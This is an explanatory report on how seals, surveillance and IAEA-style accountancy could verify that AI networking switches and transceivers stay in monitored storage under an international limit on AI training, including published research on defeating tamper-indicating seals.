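# Tamper-evident seals and surveillance for stored AI networking equipment

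## What would be locked away, and how would anyone know it stayed there?

Sealed storage of AI networking equipment is one possible way to enforce an international halt or cap on the training of large AI models. A state or company would remove the switches and optical transceivers that join AI chips into large clusters, put them in a declared warehouse (the store), and let foreign or international inspectors check that they stay there. The host is the state or company on whose territory the store stands. Without the removed parts, the chips would still run, but only in small groups.

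The model for such checks is nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. IAEA inspectors cannot stop a state from taking its own material, but they can make a secret removal likely to be discovered. Similarly, the host of a store of switches controls the building and the roads around it, so seals and cameras would reveal a removal but not block it. A host that cheats in secret can either withdraw equipment, which leaves a shortage, or swap it for something else.

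No AI agreement has yet created a sealed and monitored store of networking equipment. Most evidence on how well one would work comes by analogy from nuclear inspections, tests of seals, methods for authenticating hardware, and cases of export-control evasion.

### Why large-scale training depends on the network

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). A server holds a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the cluster on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, where each server has eight GPUs, each with its own network card. Short connections inside the server let its GPUs exchange data quickly. Traffic to other servers leaves through the network cards and passes through switches, devices that route data between servers. Optical fibre connections have a transceiver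 at each end, a small pluggable module that turns electrical signals into light and back.

In each training step, many copies of the model process different shares of the data and compute gradients, long lists of numbers that specify how far to adjust each of the model's parameters. The copies have to pool their gradients before the next step, or they would drift apart. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026), by engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, explains that the GPUs in a large run work in lock-step, so each round of communication lasts as long as its slowest transfer. The paper reports that during a production run on 50,000 GPUs, one transceiver on a switch briefly dropped its four links in quick succession, and the whole run lost about a quarter of its speed for a minute.

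Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, makes far smaller demands on the network. A copy of the model takes in text and puts out text, and it needs nothing from the other copies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, supervised their project. The estimate runs as follows:

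- For training, the gradients take two bytes per parameter, or about 1.34 × 10¹² bytes per step. Each node (a server or a tightly connected group of accelerators) both sends and receives that amount. With a step every ten seconds, the traffic averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which the two researchers round down to 10¹¹.
- For inference, a node of 72 GPUs that handles 10,000 tokens per second per GPU (a token is a word or a piece of one), at two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶.

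Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between nodes as inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a similar ratio on a small test cluster, where training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second between two servers and inference about 10 kilobytes per second. Their test used only four GPUs and small models, and the ten-second step is an order-of-magnitude guess. But either number could be off by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion for ordinary large-scale pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The conclusion is weaker for training methods that need little communication, such as those in which servers synchronise only once every few hundred steps.

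Some inference, however, does need a fast network between servers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta spreads some models over several servers, which exchange a few megabytes at a time and cannot tolerate much delay. A host that serves such models would ask to keep some of its switches. The parties would have to agree on how many before any equipment was packed, and monitoring the store would not account for the switches that stayed in use.

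### Proposals to disconnect or register the equipment

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments could physically remove the high-speed cables between server racks and replace them with copper connections that run at internet speeds, for example 100 megabytes per second. By the estimate above, a node on such a connection would need about 3.7 hours to send the gradients of a single step that now takes ten seconds. The connection would still have a hundred times the bandwidth that inference requires.

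The post puts the existing cables at about 400 gigabytes per second, which is too high for a single cable. Manufacturers rate these links in gigabits, and a gigabit is an eighth of a gigabyte. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* notes that a 400-gigabit-per-second DeepSeek network card carries 50 gigabytes per second. Eight such cards carry 400 gigabytes per second, so the post's number fits a whole eight-GPU server. The error doesn't affect the argument, since even 50 gigabytes per second is 500 times the speed of the proposed replacement. The author thinks that governments could securely remove the cables with a year of preparation, but doubts that limits on communication alone would slow reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) very much. The post doesn't say where the removed cables would go or who would watch them.

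MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to an inventory. It counts networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as "AI hardware". Its rules apply to any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between their servers, or if they work together over a network. Each party would submit a register of all such clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and their "associated interconnects".

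Other clauses in the draft would work well for stored equipment. A party must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and the treaty's technical body may demand chain-of-custody records. Broken or surplus chips count as working chips until that body has certified their destruction. But these clauses cover chips, and the article that contains them has no rule for keeping switches or transceivers apart from the chips they once served. A switch moved from a data centre to a warehouse might be missing from the next register.

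Nobody appears to have published a design for a sealed store of AI networking equipment. The nearest technical work, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin survey and add to, leaves the equipment in place and either caps the traffic or taps the cables to inspect it. Both approaches depend on trustworthy measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software prototype "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the host's machines. Checking that stored equipment is still in place is simpler than measuring traffic, but the equipment can't be used while it is stored, and someone has to know exactly which items should be there.

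### What nuclear inspectors do about objects they cannot watch

The IAEA has worked on that problem for sixty years. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats accountancy as the fundamental measure and everything else as a complement to it. In accountancy, the operator records what is present and what has moved, the state reports those records, and inspectors verify them independently. For the store, the records would list every switch and transceiver, the crate or pallet that holds it, and each arrival and departure.

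A store of network equipment would be what the IAEA calls an item facility, as a store of reactor fuel is. The material in an item facility stays in discrete, intact pieces, and inspectors count them, identify them and check that nobody has altered them. The store's records should therefore account for every transceiver, which is an advantage over much of the nuclear industry. At plants that process nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, inspectors work with measurements, and some material always remains unaccounted for within the margin of error. Confirming what an item is would be harder than it is for nuclear fuel, because a transceiver in a closed crate doesn't emit radiation that an instrument can measure from outside.

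Inspectors cannot recount everything every week, so they try to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken assurance that nobody has moved, changed or replaced an item since it was verified. They do this through containment, meaning the walls, containers and other physical barriers that limit access to the items, and surveillance, meaning observation by inspectors or by recording devices such as cameras. A seal joins the movable parts of a barrier, such as a lid and a box, and shows whether someone has opened it. The IAEA insists that inspectors examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, because the host could cut through the back of a crate and leave the seal on its lid intact.

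Storage of spent reactor fuel shows how inspection, seals and surveillance can work together. Inspectors verify the fuel before the operator closes it into a heavy container, because checking it again afterwards is difficult and expensive. In such cases the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that if one fails the other still holds. An inspector would have to lift the container to examine its underside, so the IAEA can instead run a seal between the container and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, the container has not moved and nobody has reached the bottom. Tall stacks of palletized switches would also have surfaces that inspectors couldn't see, and the same method might work for them.

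According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors may also seal items they have not yet verified, to "freeze" them until they can. With millions of transceivers coming out of data centres at once, a store would probably have to begin this way, and until the inspectors caught up, they would have only the host's word for what the sealed crates contained. The IAEA also warns that a broken seal or a gap in a recording does not necessarily mean that anything is missing. Inspectors have to check the items themselves to find out, so a store needs some way to re-check a crate's contents after an alarm.

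Even perfect continuity of knowledge covers only what the host declared. In the 1990s, after inspectors had discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states, the IAEA set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Seals and cameras on a warehouse can help verify correctness but not completeness, because they can't detect switches that never entered the warehouse or were made later.

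### How a host could cheat

The IAEA lists the methods by which a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material. Most of them carry over to network equipment with little change:

- The host removes equipment and falsifies the records. It could enter a shipment to another declared site that never took place, or write off working transceivers as broken. It could also understate what came out of the data centre in the first place, so that part of the equipment never reaches the books.
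- The host removes equipment and leaves dummies. The IAEA's own example is dummy fuel assemblies. In a crate of transceivers, the dummies might be empty housings, failed units or older and slower models with the same outer shape.
- The host borrows equipment from another site for the length of an inspection. Ordinary data centres use switches too, so lenders may be easy to find. Borrowing works if the inspectors only count, or if they cannot tell one unit from another of the same model.
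- The host tampers with seals or cameras. It might open a seal and close it again without a trace, fit a counterfeit, get into the crate by another route, or feed old pictures to a camera.
- The host obstructs access. A locked gate, a safety closure or a dispute over visas can buy the days it takes to bring equipment back or to finish a swap.

At a nuclear plant that handles bulk material, a state can hide a small theft within the margin of measurement error. A store of countable items has no such margin, but a host could report stolen parts as broken. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, report that large clusters need hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and that a "non-negligible portion" of them malfunction. A host could therefore write off a few per cent of its optical parts each year without arousing suspicion. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip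 counts as a working one until its destruction is certified. This rule would close the gap if the parties extended it to transceivers and switches.

A host would probably combine several of these methods. To swap equipment out of a sealed crate, it would need dummies and a way past the seal, and it might use false records to explain why a truck came. The host also chooses how quickly to remove equipment. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. It also notes that concealment may begin before the removal. This makes the packing stage especially vulnerable, because a host that fills some crates with dummies in the data centre, before the first seal goes on, never has to defeat a seal.

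### An example store

There is no real store to measure, so the numbers needed to judge these checks have to come from an assumed one. Suppose each cluster covered by the agreement has a fat-tree network, a common layout with three tiers of identical switches. *Post-Quantum Cryptography in Data Centres* (Pedone and Pirandola, 2026) gives the general formulas. If each switch has k ports, the network connects k³/4 endpoints with 5k²/4 switches and has three sets of k³/4 links.

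With 64-port switches and one network card per accelerator, the network consists of 64 groups, or pods. Each pod has 32 bottom-tier switches, each connected to 32 accelerators, for a total of 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 accelerators. Each bottom-tier switch uses its other 32 ports to connect to the pod's 32 middle-tier switches, so the pods contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 switches. Another 32 × 32 = 1,024 top-tier switches connect the pods, bringing the total to 5,120. The network has 65,536 links from the accelerators to the bottom tier, as many from the bottom tier to the middle, and as many from the middle to the top, or 196,608 in all. If every link is optical and has a transceiver at each end, the cluster uses 393,216 transceivers.

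We also assume, purely for convenience, that a crate holds 96 transceivers, a pallet holds 8 switches, and the store takes in the networks of ten such clusters.

| | One cluster | Whole store (ten clusters) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that the network served | 65,536 | 655,360 |
| Switches | 5,120 | 51,200 |
| Transceivers | 393,216 | 3,932,160 |
| Crates of 96 transceivers | 4,096 | 40,960 |
| Pallets of 8 switches | 640 | 6,400 |

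On average, then, one crate holds the optics for 16 accelerators and one pallet holds the switches for about 102.

Recent designs support the counts for a single cluster. Araujo and colleagues show the same network of 65,536 network cards as the conventional option with today's fastest Ethernet switches. Wang, Lei and Dong (2026), in *Multi-Plane HyperX*, also count 5,120 switches for this network. They give 393,126 optical modules, apparently with two digits transposed, since six modules per accelerator make 393,216. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* lists the same numbers of endpoints and switches but only 131,072 links, probably because its table omits the 65,536 links to the servers. Wang and colleagues assume that a switch costs $40,000 and a transceiver $1,200 in a generation with links of 1.6 terabits per second. At those prices, one cluster's equipment would cost about $680 million, and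 the store would hold about $6.8 billion worth.

Real clusters would differ from the example. Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs also has three tiers, but Si and colleagues report that the links between its zones can carry only 1/2.8 of the traffic the servers could send, so the top tier needs fewer parts. Operators may also use copper cables between the accelerators and the nearest switches, which would remove 131,072 transceivers from each cluster and leave 262,144.

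The largest difference comes from a newer layout, which splits each network card's capacity over several parallel networks, each with only two tiers. Araujo and colleagues describe clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft that use it, and Khashab and colleagues present a similar arrangement as NVIDIA's reference architecture. Araujo and colleagues estimate that this layout needs three fifths of the switches and two thirds of the optics. For 65,536 accelerators, that comes to 3,072 switches and 262,144 transceivers. Wang and colleagues give the same number of switches.

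Wang and colleagues count 2,097,152 optical modules for the same layout, exactly eight times as many. The difference would be explained if they count a separate module for every slow link, since one fast module could carry eight. Depending on the hardware, the optics of a single cluster could fill about 2,700 crates or nearly 22,000, and inspectors would need to know which before planning a count. NVIDIA's version also uses passive optical boxes that sort the fibres between cards and switches, and the parties would have to decide whether to store those too. The three-tier example has a number of transceivers between these two extremes, but more switches than the newer layout. Each switch missing from a store of the newer equipment would serve about 21 accelerators, compared with about 13 in the example.

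## How do seals show that a container was opened, and how reliable are they?

An inspector who returns to a sealed crate after months or years has to establish that the seal is the same one an inspector put there (its identity) and that nobody has opened it since (its integrity). The inspector needs both checks because a host might replace the seal with a perfect copy, or open and reclose the original without leaving a trace.

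The IAEA closes fuel containers under water with a bolt that lets inspectors check separately which bolt it is and whether it has stayed in place. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a handbook of inspection methods, the bolt contains a random arrangement of metal discs, which identifies it, and a part that breaks when someone tries to take the bolt out. The inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the echoes with a recording from the day of installation. If the breakable part has broken, the inspector can still identify the bolt from its discs.

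### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's most common seal is a copper-and-brass cap, no larger than a coin, that closes over a loop of wire. Inspectors have used it since the 1960s. Marks inside the cap identify each seal. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024) describes how staff add an identification number and a random pattern of scratches by hand. The IAEA records these marks for reference before it issues the seal to an inspector.

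At the site, the inspector runs the wire through the closure, for instance through matching holes in a box and its lid, brings the ends together inside the seal and snaps the cap onto its base. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure for signs of tampering, cuts the wire, and takes the whole seal to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, according to Wagman's 2022 IAEA magazine article, *Small device, big effect*. Staff there compare the scratches and the random smears of solder on the same surface with the earlier images. Tampering changes these marks, according to the IAEA's 2014 photo essay *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, so a mismatch could mean that the seal is a counterfeit or that someone forced open the original. The agency uses each metal seal only once, so if the container has to stay closed, the inspector attaches a new one before leaving.

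Inspectors also need to check the seal's wire, because a host that could cut and repair it could open the container without touching the cap. In 2011 the IAEA was preparing to test wires with an eddy-current probe, which finds flaws in metal by inducing small currents in it.

An examination in Vienna takes place out of the host's sight, but it is slow and laborious. At a store of networking equipment, the time a seal spent in transit and in the queue would add to the detection delay, the time from a withdrawal or swap to its discovery. The queue could be long, because checking one seal on each of the example store's 47,360 crates and pallets once a year would exceed the IAEA's worldwide workload. In 2009 the agency removed and examined 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place, and its *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* gives a total of 27,900 for 2021.

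### Checking a seal without removing it

The IAEA is replacing the metal cap with the field verifiable passive seal, which inspectors can check on site. "Passive" means the seal needs no power while in place. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough clear plastic, and its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. An inspector attaches it without tools, takes three reference photographs with a handheld reader and enters the location. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with the same kind of reader and compares the pictures. The reader also records who attached and checked each seal, where and when, which inspectors used to track by hand.

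This arrangement produces a result within minutes, but it moves some of the risk from the seal to the reader and the database. If a host could alter the reference photographs or the software that compares them, a counterfeit seal might pass. The photographs go to Vienna after installation, so the agency holds a set that the host cannot easily access.

The new seal was in pilot use in 2022, and the IAEA planned to use it more widely from 2023 and eventually to replace every metal cap. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes the replacement as gradual and gives no number. Some metal caps were still in use in mid-2025, but the agency does not appear to have published a count since then, so outsiders cannot tell what share had been replaced by 2026.

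Inspectors have been able to check another passive seal, COBRA, in place for much longer. It uses a loop of many plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes the seal, the fibre ends settle into a random pattern. The inspector shines light into the loop, photographs the magnified pattern of bright ends, and compares it with a new photograph on each later visit. Inspectors can check both identity and integrity from the same picture, because the pattern is unique and a severed fibre would no longer carry light through the loop. A later version, COBRA V, also has reflective metal particles in its plastic body that form a second random pattern in the photograph. In 2014 the IAEA had about 1,000 COBRA seals in the field.

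Adhesive seals are simpler still. The agency has one that deforms visibly if someone peels it off and sticks it back, but the agency restricts adhesive seals to jobs of 24 hours or less. In a storage facility, they might keep a crate closed after packing until an inspector arrives with a better seal.

### Seals that record each opening

A passive seal can show that someone opened a container, but not when or how often, whereas electronic seals keep a log. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends a pulse of light round a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds. If a pulse doesn't return, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. The fibre's core is only 9 micrometres across, and the IAEA knew of no way to splice it in the interval between two pulses.

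The seal encrypts and authenticates its messages with secret cryptographic keys, so a copy without the keys could not pass for the original. Switches and a web of fine wire inside the housing detect any attempt to open or drill into it, and the seal then erases its keys. The main batteries last two years. If they run out, a reserve battery that lasts about ten years ensures that the seal can still detect tampering and erase its keys.

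The loop can be more than a kilometre long, and up to 32 seals can share one connection. Inspectors can read the seals remotely if the host allows the data to leave the site. The host's own staff may also attach an electronic seal, provided that IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. These are large advantages over a metal cap for a warehouse that has to open occasionally for fire checks or repairs, because a metal cap would need an inspector's visit each time.

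By mid-2025 the IAEA had begun to replace this system too. Its successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version. The IAEA reported that its electronic seals and other monitoring systems in the field had exceeded 99.9 per cent availability over the year. It defines availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to uses, so the figure measures how rarely the equipment breaks down, not how likely a seal is to reveal a skilled attack.

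### Crates, freight containers and warehouse doors

Even a perfect seal doesn't help if someone can get into the container without disturbing it. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, examined voting machines as an expert witness in a New Jersey lawsuit. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) reports that one county's seal was so flexible that he could remove the cover over the computer with the seal still in place. The state later added more seals, but other researchers showed that they could rig the machine through parts that no seal covered.

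The IAEA has a laser scanner for checking a container's walls and welds. It makes a three-dimensional map of the surface's cracks, pits, dents and corrosion, which inspectors can compare with an earlier map to see whether someone has cut the metal and rewelded it. In 2024 inspectors used the scanner to verify casks of spent fuel in Canada. A related instrument identifies individual cylinders of uranium hexafluoride by the fine irregularities of their surfaces.

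For the store, the parties could put seals on crates, on freight containers or on the doors of the warehouse. (The seals and lasers come from nuclear practice. How they would work on these containers is inference.)

A crate is the smallest unit and the hardest to seal. Transceivers normally ship in light packaging, and a cardboard or thin wooden crate is easy to cut and has no durable surface to scan. The parties would do better to specify a rigid metal crate with few joints, with the seal's loop passing through both the lid and the body. But if each crate is sealed separately, one undetected failure exposes the optics for only 16 accelerators in the example store.

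A crate seal shows whether anyone has opened the crate, but a host could still carry the whole crate away with its seal intact. Inspectors therefore have to find every numbered seal on their list and make sure that a crate with the right number is not a copy with a counterfeit seal.

Freight containers would reduce the number of closures. If, for illustration, each held 200 crates, about 205 containers would hold all the transceivers in the store, and one failure would expose the optics for 3,200 accelerators. The steel walls would suit laser mapping better than cardboard or wood, but cranes and trucks dent containers when moving them, so inspectors would have to make the reference map after the container was in its final place. They would also have to inspect the floor and check that the doors could not be removed without breaking the seal.

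A seal on the warehouse door covers the most equipment with the least work, but a warehouse is also the largest container and the one with the most other ways in. Someone could bypass the door through the walls, roof, floor, ventilation shafts or emergency exits, and the host built the building or at least controls it. An electronic seal would record that the door stood open for forty minutes on a certain night, but not what was taken out. Its log would be most useful together with seals on the crates inside, because inspectors could come and examine the crates after an unexplained opening. At some nuclear fuel stores, the IAEA now uses a laser curtain, which detects anyone who enters a defined area, as an alternative to sealing each cask.

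### Published attacks

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team did the best-known public research on defeating seals, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. Simply tearing a seal off is not a defeat, because the next inspector would notice. In *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), a Los Alamos presentation on how to test seals, the team stresses that defeating a seal is mostly a matter of fooling people, unlike breaking a lock or a safe.

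In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported that they had learned how to defeat all 94 seals they studied. These included both passive and electronic seals developed by companies or the US government. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the work to 198 seals and 289 attacks, and again learned how to defeat every seal. Many of the seals were in use in critical applications.

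The fullest figures come from Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, a short article for companies that protect utility meters. It covers 244 seals and 393 attacks, and these totals probably include the earlier ones. The seals ranged from simple mechanical devices to advanced electronic ones, and the dearest cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The team defeated every one with tools and supplies that almost anyone could get. The times are for one well-practised person working alone:

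| Fastest attack on each of the 244 seals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

A seal's price had almost no relation to its security. The correlation between price and the time needed to defeat a seal was 0.10, and each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds. Johnston states that even the seals used in nuclear applications could be defeated without a high-tech attack.

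At the median speed, the seals would delay a host very little. To reconnect 1,024 accelerators with equipment in the same proportions as the example store, a host would need 64 crates of transceivers and 10 pallets of switches. If each crate and pallet had one seal, a practised person could get past all 74 seals in about 53 minutes, which is less time than it would take to move the crates.

The evidence for these defeats varies a good deal in quality. For 7 per cent of the 393 attacks, or about 28, the people who used or inspected the seals failed to notice anything in blind or double-blind tests. For another 7 per cent, they missed the attack in informal tests. The team demonstrated 22 per cent of the attacks to users, who agreed that they would work, and convinced users about another 30 per cent with only a briefing. The remaining 34 per cent rest on the team's own judgement, because it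 had no user or application to test against. The claim that all these seals can fail is therefore well supported by expert opinion, but the team tested only about one attack in seven on users or inspectors.

### New Jersey's voting machines

Appel's study is useful because he began as an amateur. New Jersey intended to rely mainly on seals to prevent someone from replacing the software in its voting machines. Between 2008 and 2010, the state used or proposed one set of seals after another, changing them as the plaintiffs' experts reported defeating them. Appel defeated several types with ordinary workshop tools, including one in 50 seconds on his first attempt on a real machine. In court, Johnston demonstrated attacks on a later set.

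Officials' handling of the seals was worse than the seals themselves. Poll workers were supposed to write down the number of each seal they removed, but in a sample of 50 reports from the February 2008 primary, only half had a seal number in the space provided. Appel and a team of observers watched five precincts close their polls that November. In about half of the precincts, workers did not know what to do with the seals, and in two they left the seals on the floor. Nobody had trained the workers to look for tampering. No county refused to certify an election because of missing seal numbers.

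The state's attempts to fix the problem also show that a stronger seal can make matters worse. It proposed a tape so sticky that the state's director of elections ruined nine pieces in a row before getting one to work, and the pieces that worked had gaps that an inspector might have taken for tampering. The proposal also put six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that he had never seen more than three on anything, even in high-security uses such as nuclear safeguards, and that so many would reduce security because inspectors could not give enough attention to any of them.

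From this experience Appel drew up eight conditions that a system of numbered seals has to meet:

- The seal is in place whenever an attacker can reach the container.
- Nobody can get in without removing or defeating the seal.
- It is hard to remove the seal and put it back without leaving evidence.
- It is hard to replace the seal with a different one.
- The users keep organised records of which seal is on which container, and protect those records.
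- They inspect the seals regularly and compare the numbers with the records.
- They train the inspectors.
- Somebody acts when an inspector reports a problem.

If any one of these conditions fails, the seals are likely to be ineffective. Attack tests like Johnston's mainly concern the third and fourth conditions, so even if every weakness in the seals were fixed, a treaty could still fail because of bad records or an alarm that nobody acts on.

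Appel also says that seals can work when the container is designed for sealing, the seals are needed for a limited time, attackers have limited access, and the institution has good reasons to report anomalies. A store of networking equipment would meet two of these conditions, because the parties could design the crates, and foreign inspectors would have stronger reasons to report a broken seal than election officials who have to defend their own results. But the seals would have to last for years, and the host would have unlimited access between visits.

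### What these tests can show about IAEA seals

Johnston judged each attack against the inspection procedure that the seal's users followed in the field. If he could not find one, he used the manufacturer's recommended procedure or devised a typical one. Neither the 2006 article nor the summary of the 2002 study gives separate results for the IAEA's seals or reports whether any attack went undetected when a seal was examined in Vienna against images from before its first use. A median of 43 seconds to fool someone looking at a seal on a meter box is poor evidence of how well that examination detects attacks. The tests are also too old to cover the field verifiable seal or the new electronic one.

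According to its handbook, the IAEA has an independent body assess the vulnerabilities of every seal it authorises. The handbook doesn't give the results, so outsiders have to trust the agency's judgment of its seals. This secrecy makes sense because publishing a weakness would help anyone trying to cheat. Rival states would find it harder to accept if each had to trust the other's choice of seal, and they would probably want to test samples themselves.

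Other differences favour the host. Johnston's figures are for one person using low-tech methods. A host state could use a laboratory, study the hundreds of genuine seals in its own warehouse, and practise for months before touching a crate.

A seal that can be defeated is still useful, however, because a host must defeat many seals undetected to obtain a useful amount of equipment. Suppose the host attacks all 74 seals in the earlier example and inspectors examine every one. If each attack independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a sign that the inspectors notice, they have a 1 − 0.95⁷⁴, or about 98 per cent, chance of noticing at least one. If the chance per attack is 1 per cent, the overall chance is still about 52 per cent. The 5 and 1 per cent figures are assumptions, and the independence is doubtful. Johnston counted a seal as defeated only when the attack reliably fooled the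 inspection, and an attack that reliably fools an inspection once will tend to fool it 74 times. The host would then risk detection mostly through careless work on individual crates.

When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced some of the team's research, it noted that seals are one part of a security programme, and that defeating a seal does not mean the whole programme has failed. This reasoning applies to the IAEA, which also counts and checks the items, but not to a store that relies on seals alone.

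### Procedures, training and replacement

In response to his results, Johnston proposed improving how people use seals. He reports that 60 per cent of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often involve changes to installation and inspection than to the seal itself. Another 27 per cent have countermeasures that are feasible but harder or more expensive. He lists no practical remedy for the remaining 13 per cent, about 51 attacks. The 2002 study found that users almost never adopt the simple changes.

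Inspectors would also need to know what an attack on their seal looks like. Johnston recommends that they handle many samples of attacked seals and practise on them. In the slides *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) adds that no seal is best for every purpose. The choice depends on the containers, hasps and doors, the adversary, and the time and money available. A new inspectorate for networking equipment would have to choose the crate and the seal together, pay people to attack the combination, and train its inspectors on the results, rather than simply copy the IAEA's catalogue.

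Inspectors may not be able to apply all the seals themselves. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considers a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel, where transport casks would need sealing and unsealing almost every day for decades. Having inspectors do all of this would be an onerous burden on the IAEA, so the paper examines seals that the operator's staff could apply and remove. Inspectors would face the same pressure at a store for networking equipment while data centres were packing it. But seals applied by the host during packing would not reveal whether it had already filled the crates with dummy equipment.

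White and colleagues give two reasons to replace seals regularly. The longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it and to exploit the opened container. An adversary can also exploit any weakness in a design for as long as that design stays in service. The second reason applies fairly strongly to the metal cap, which dates from the 1960s. Changing the design is slow, though. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) write as IAEA staff that the agency has to balance cost, security and ease of use when it replaces a seal so deeply embedded in the culture of safeguards.

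### Newer designs, and the trouble with Puck

Johnston sees a basic flaw in conventional seals. They must preserve evidence of tampering until the next inspection, which gives an attacker time to hide or erase that evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of "anti-evidence" seals, which store a piece of information when the inspector installs them and destroy it at the first sign of tampering. The attacker then has no evidence to hide and cannot restore the destroyed information. Some prototypes could also confirm that the inspector had checked the seal, which would have been useful in New Jersey. The IAEA's electronic seals partly follow the anti-evidence principle by erasing their keys.

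Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) has developed a cube-shaped loop seal for arms control and safeguards. According to SRNL's *Hydra Tamper Indicating Seal* (2023), inspectors can check the seal in place, the loop needs no knots or crimps, and the seal has three-dimensional marks for authentication. These descriptions come from the developer and provide little information about how well the seal resists attack.

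Sandia has published much more about a prototype called Puck, including its failures. White and colleagues started from about 40 requirements that the IAEA issued in 2020 for a new loop seal. One was that the wire must stay in the seal under a constant load of up to 30 kilograms. The team had planned to hold the wire with adhesive but decided that this would be too weak, according to its earlier presentation, *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023). It instead used small plastic teeth that work like those of a cable tie.

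Puck is a clear plastic disc 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high. It contains chopped, brightly coloured beads soaked in a solution that turns dark brown when it meets oxygen. The shell keeps air out, but if someone drills into it or pulls out the wire, air gets in and the beads permanently turn black. Each seal has a different arrangement of coloured fragments, which serves as its identifier.

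The team assembled 83 of these seals for testing in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet without air. Five of them, or about 6 per cent, gave false alarms before the main tests began, one after leaving the glovebox and four when the researchers inserted the wire. An inspector could tolerate this failure rate because the failures usually show within hours and a spare seal costs little, although a seal that turned black just after the inspector had left would be a nuisance. Puck was otherwise sturdy, surviving drops from 3 metres and loads of 350 pounds (about 160 kilograms).

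A more serious fault was that the seals darkened by themselves after a few months at room temperature. To find the cause, the team built 85 more in 17 variations. Every seal with openings for a wire aged noticeably, and some became dark enough within three to four months to pass for tampered ones. Only seals without openings still looked fresh after more than four months, and those cannot hold a wire. White's slides for the same conference, *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (2024), report about 20 false positives after 128 days. The slides list 70 seals (14 variations of five each) rather than 85, and if that count is right, more than a quarter had failed.

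Seals that had darkened in the heat tests still turned fully black within an hour or two when the researchers drilled into them, so the mechanism had survived. But an inspector who finds a dark seal cannot quickly tell whether age or tampering darkened it, and would have to open the crate. The researchers attribute the darkening to the rubbery plugs around the wire, which dry out and become brittle. They planned to try commercial rubber.

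Heat speeds up the darkening. Seals kept at 55 or 70 °C darkened visibly within four days, but the IAEA had asked for a seal that could withstand −50 to +150 °C for up to three years. A climate-controlled warehouse would expose Puck to milder temperatures, but a steel freight container in the summer sun might not.

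## Can inspectors tell a stored switch or transceiver from a substitute?

Counting the contents of a crate will reveal a missing transceiver but not a dummy. To find dummies, inspectors have to check both whether an item is the one they recorded when it entered the store (its identity) and whether it does what its model should do (its function). These checks have to be separate because a genuine switch may be broken and a counterfeit may work well. If inspectors checked only identity, a host could hand over broken equipment on the first day. If they tested only function, the host could borrow working equipment from another site for the inspection.

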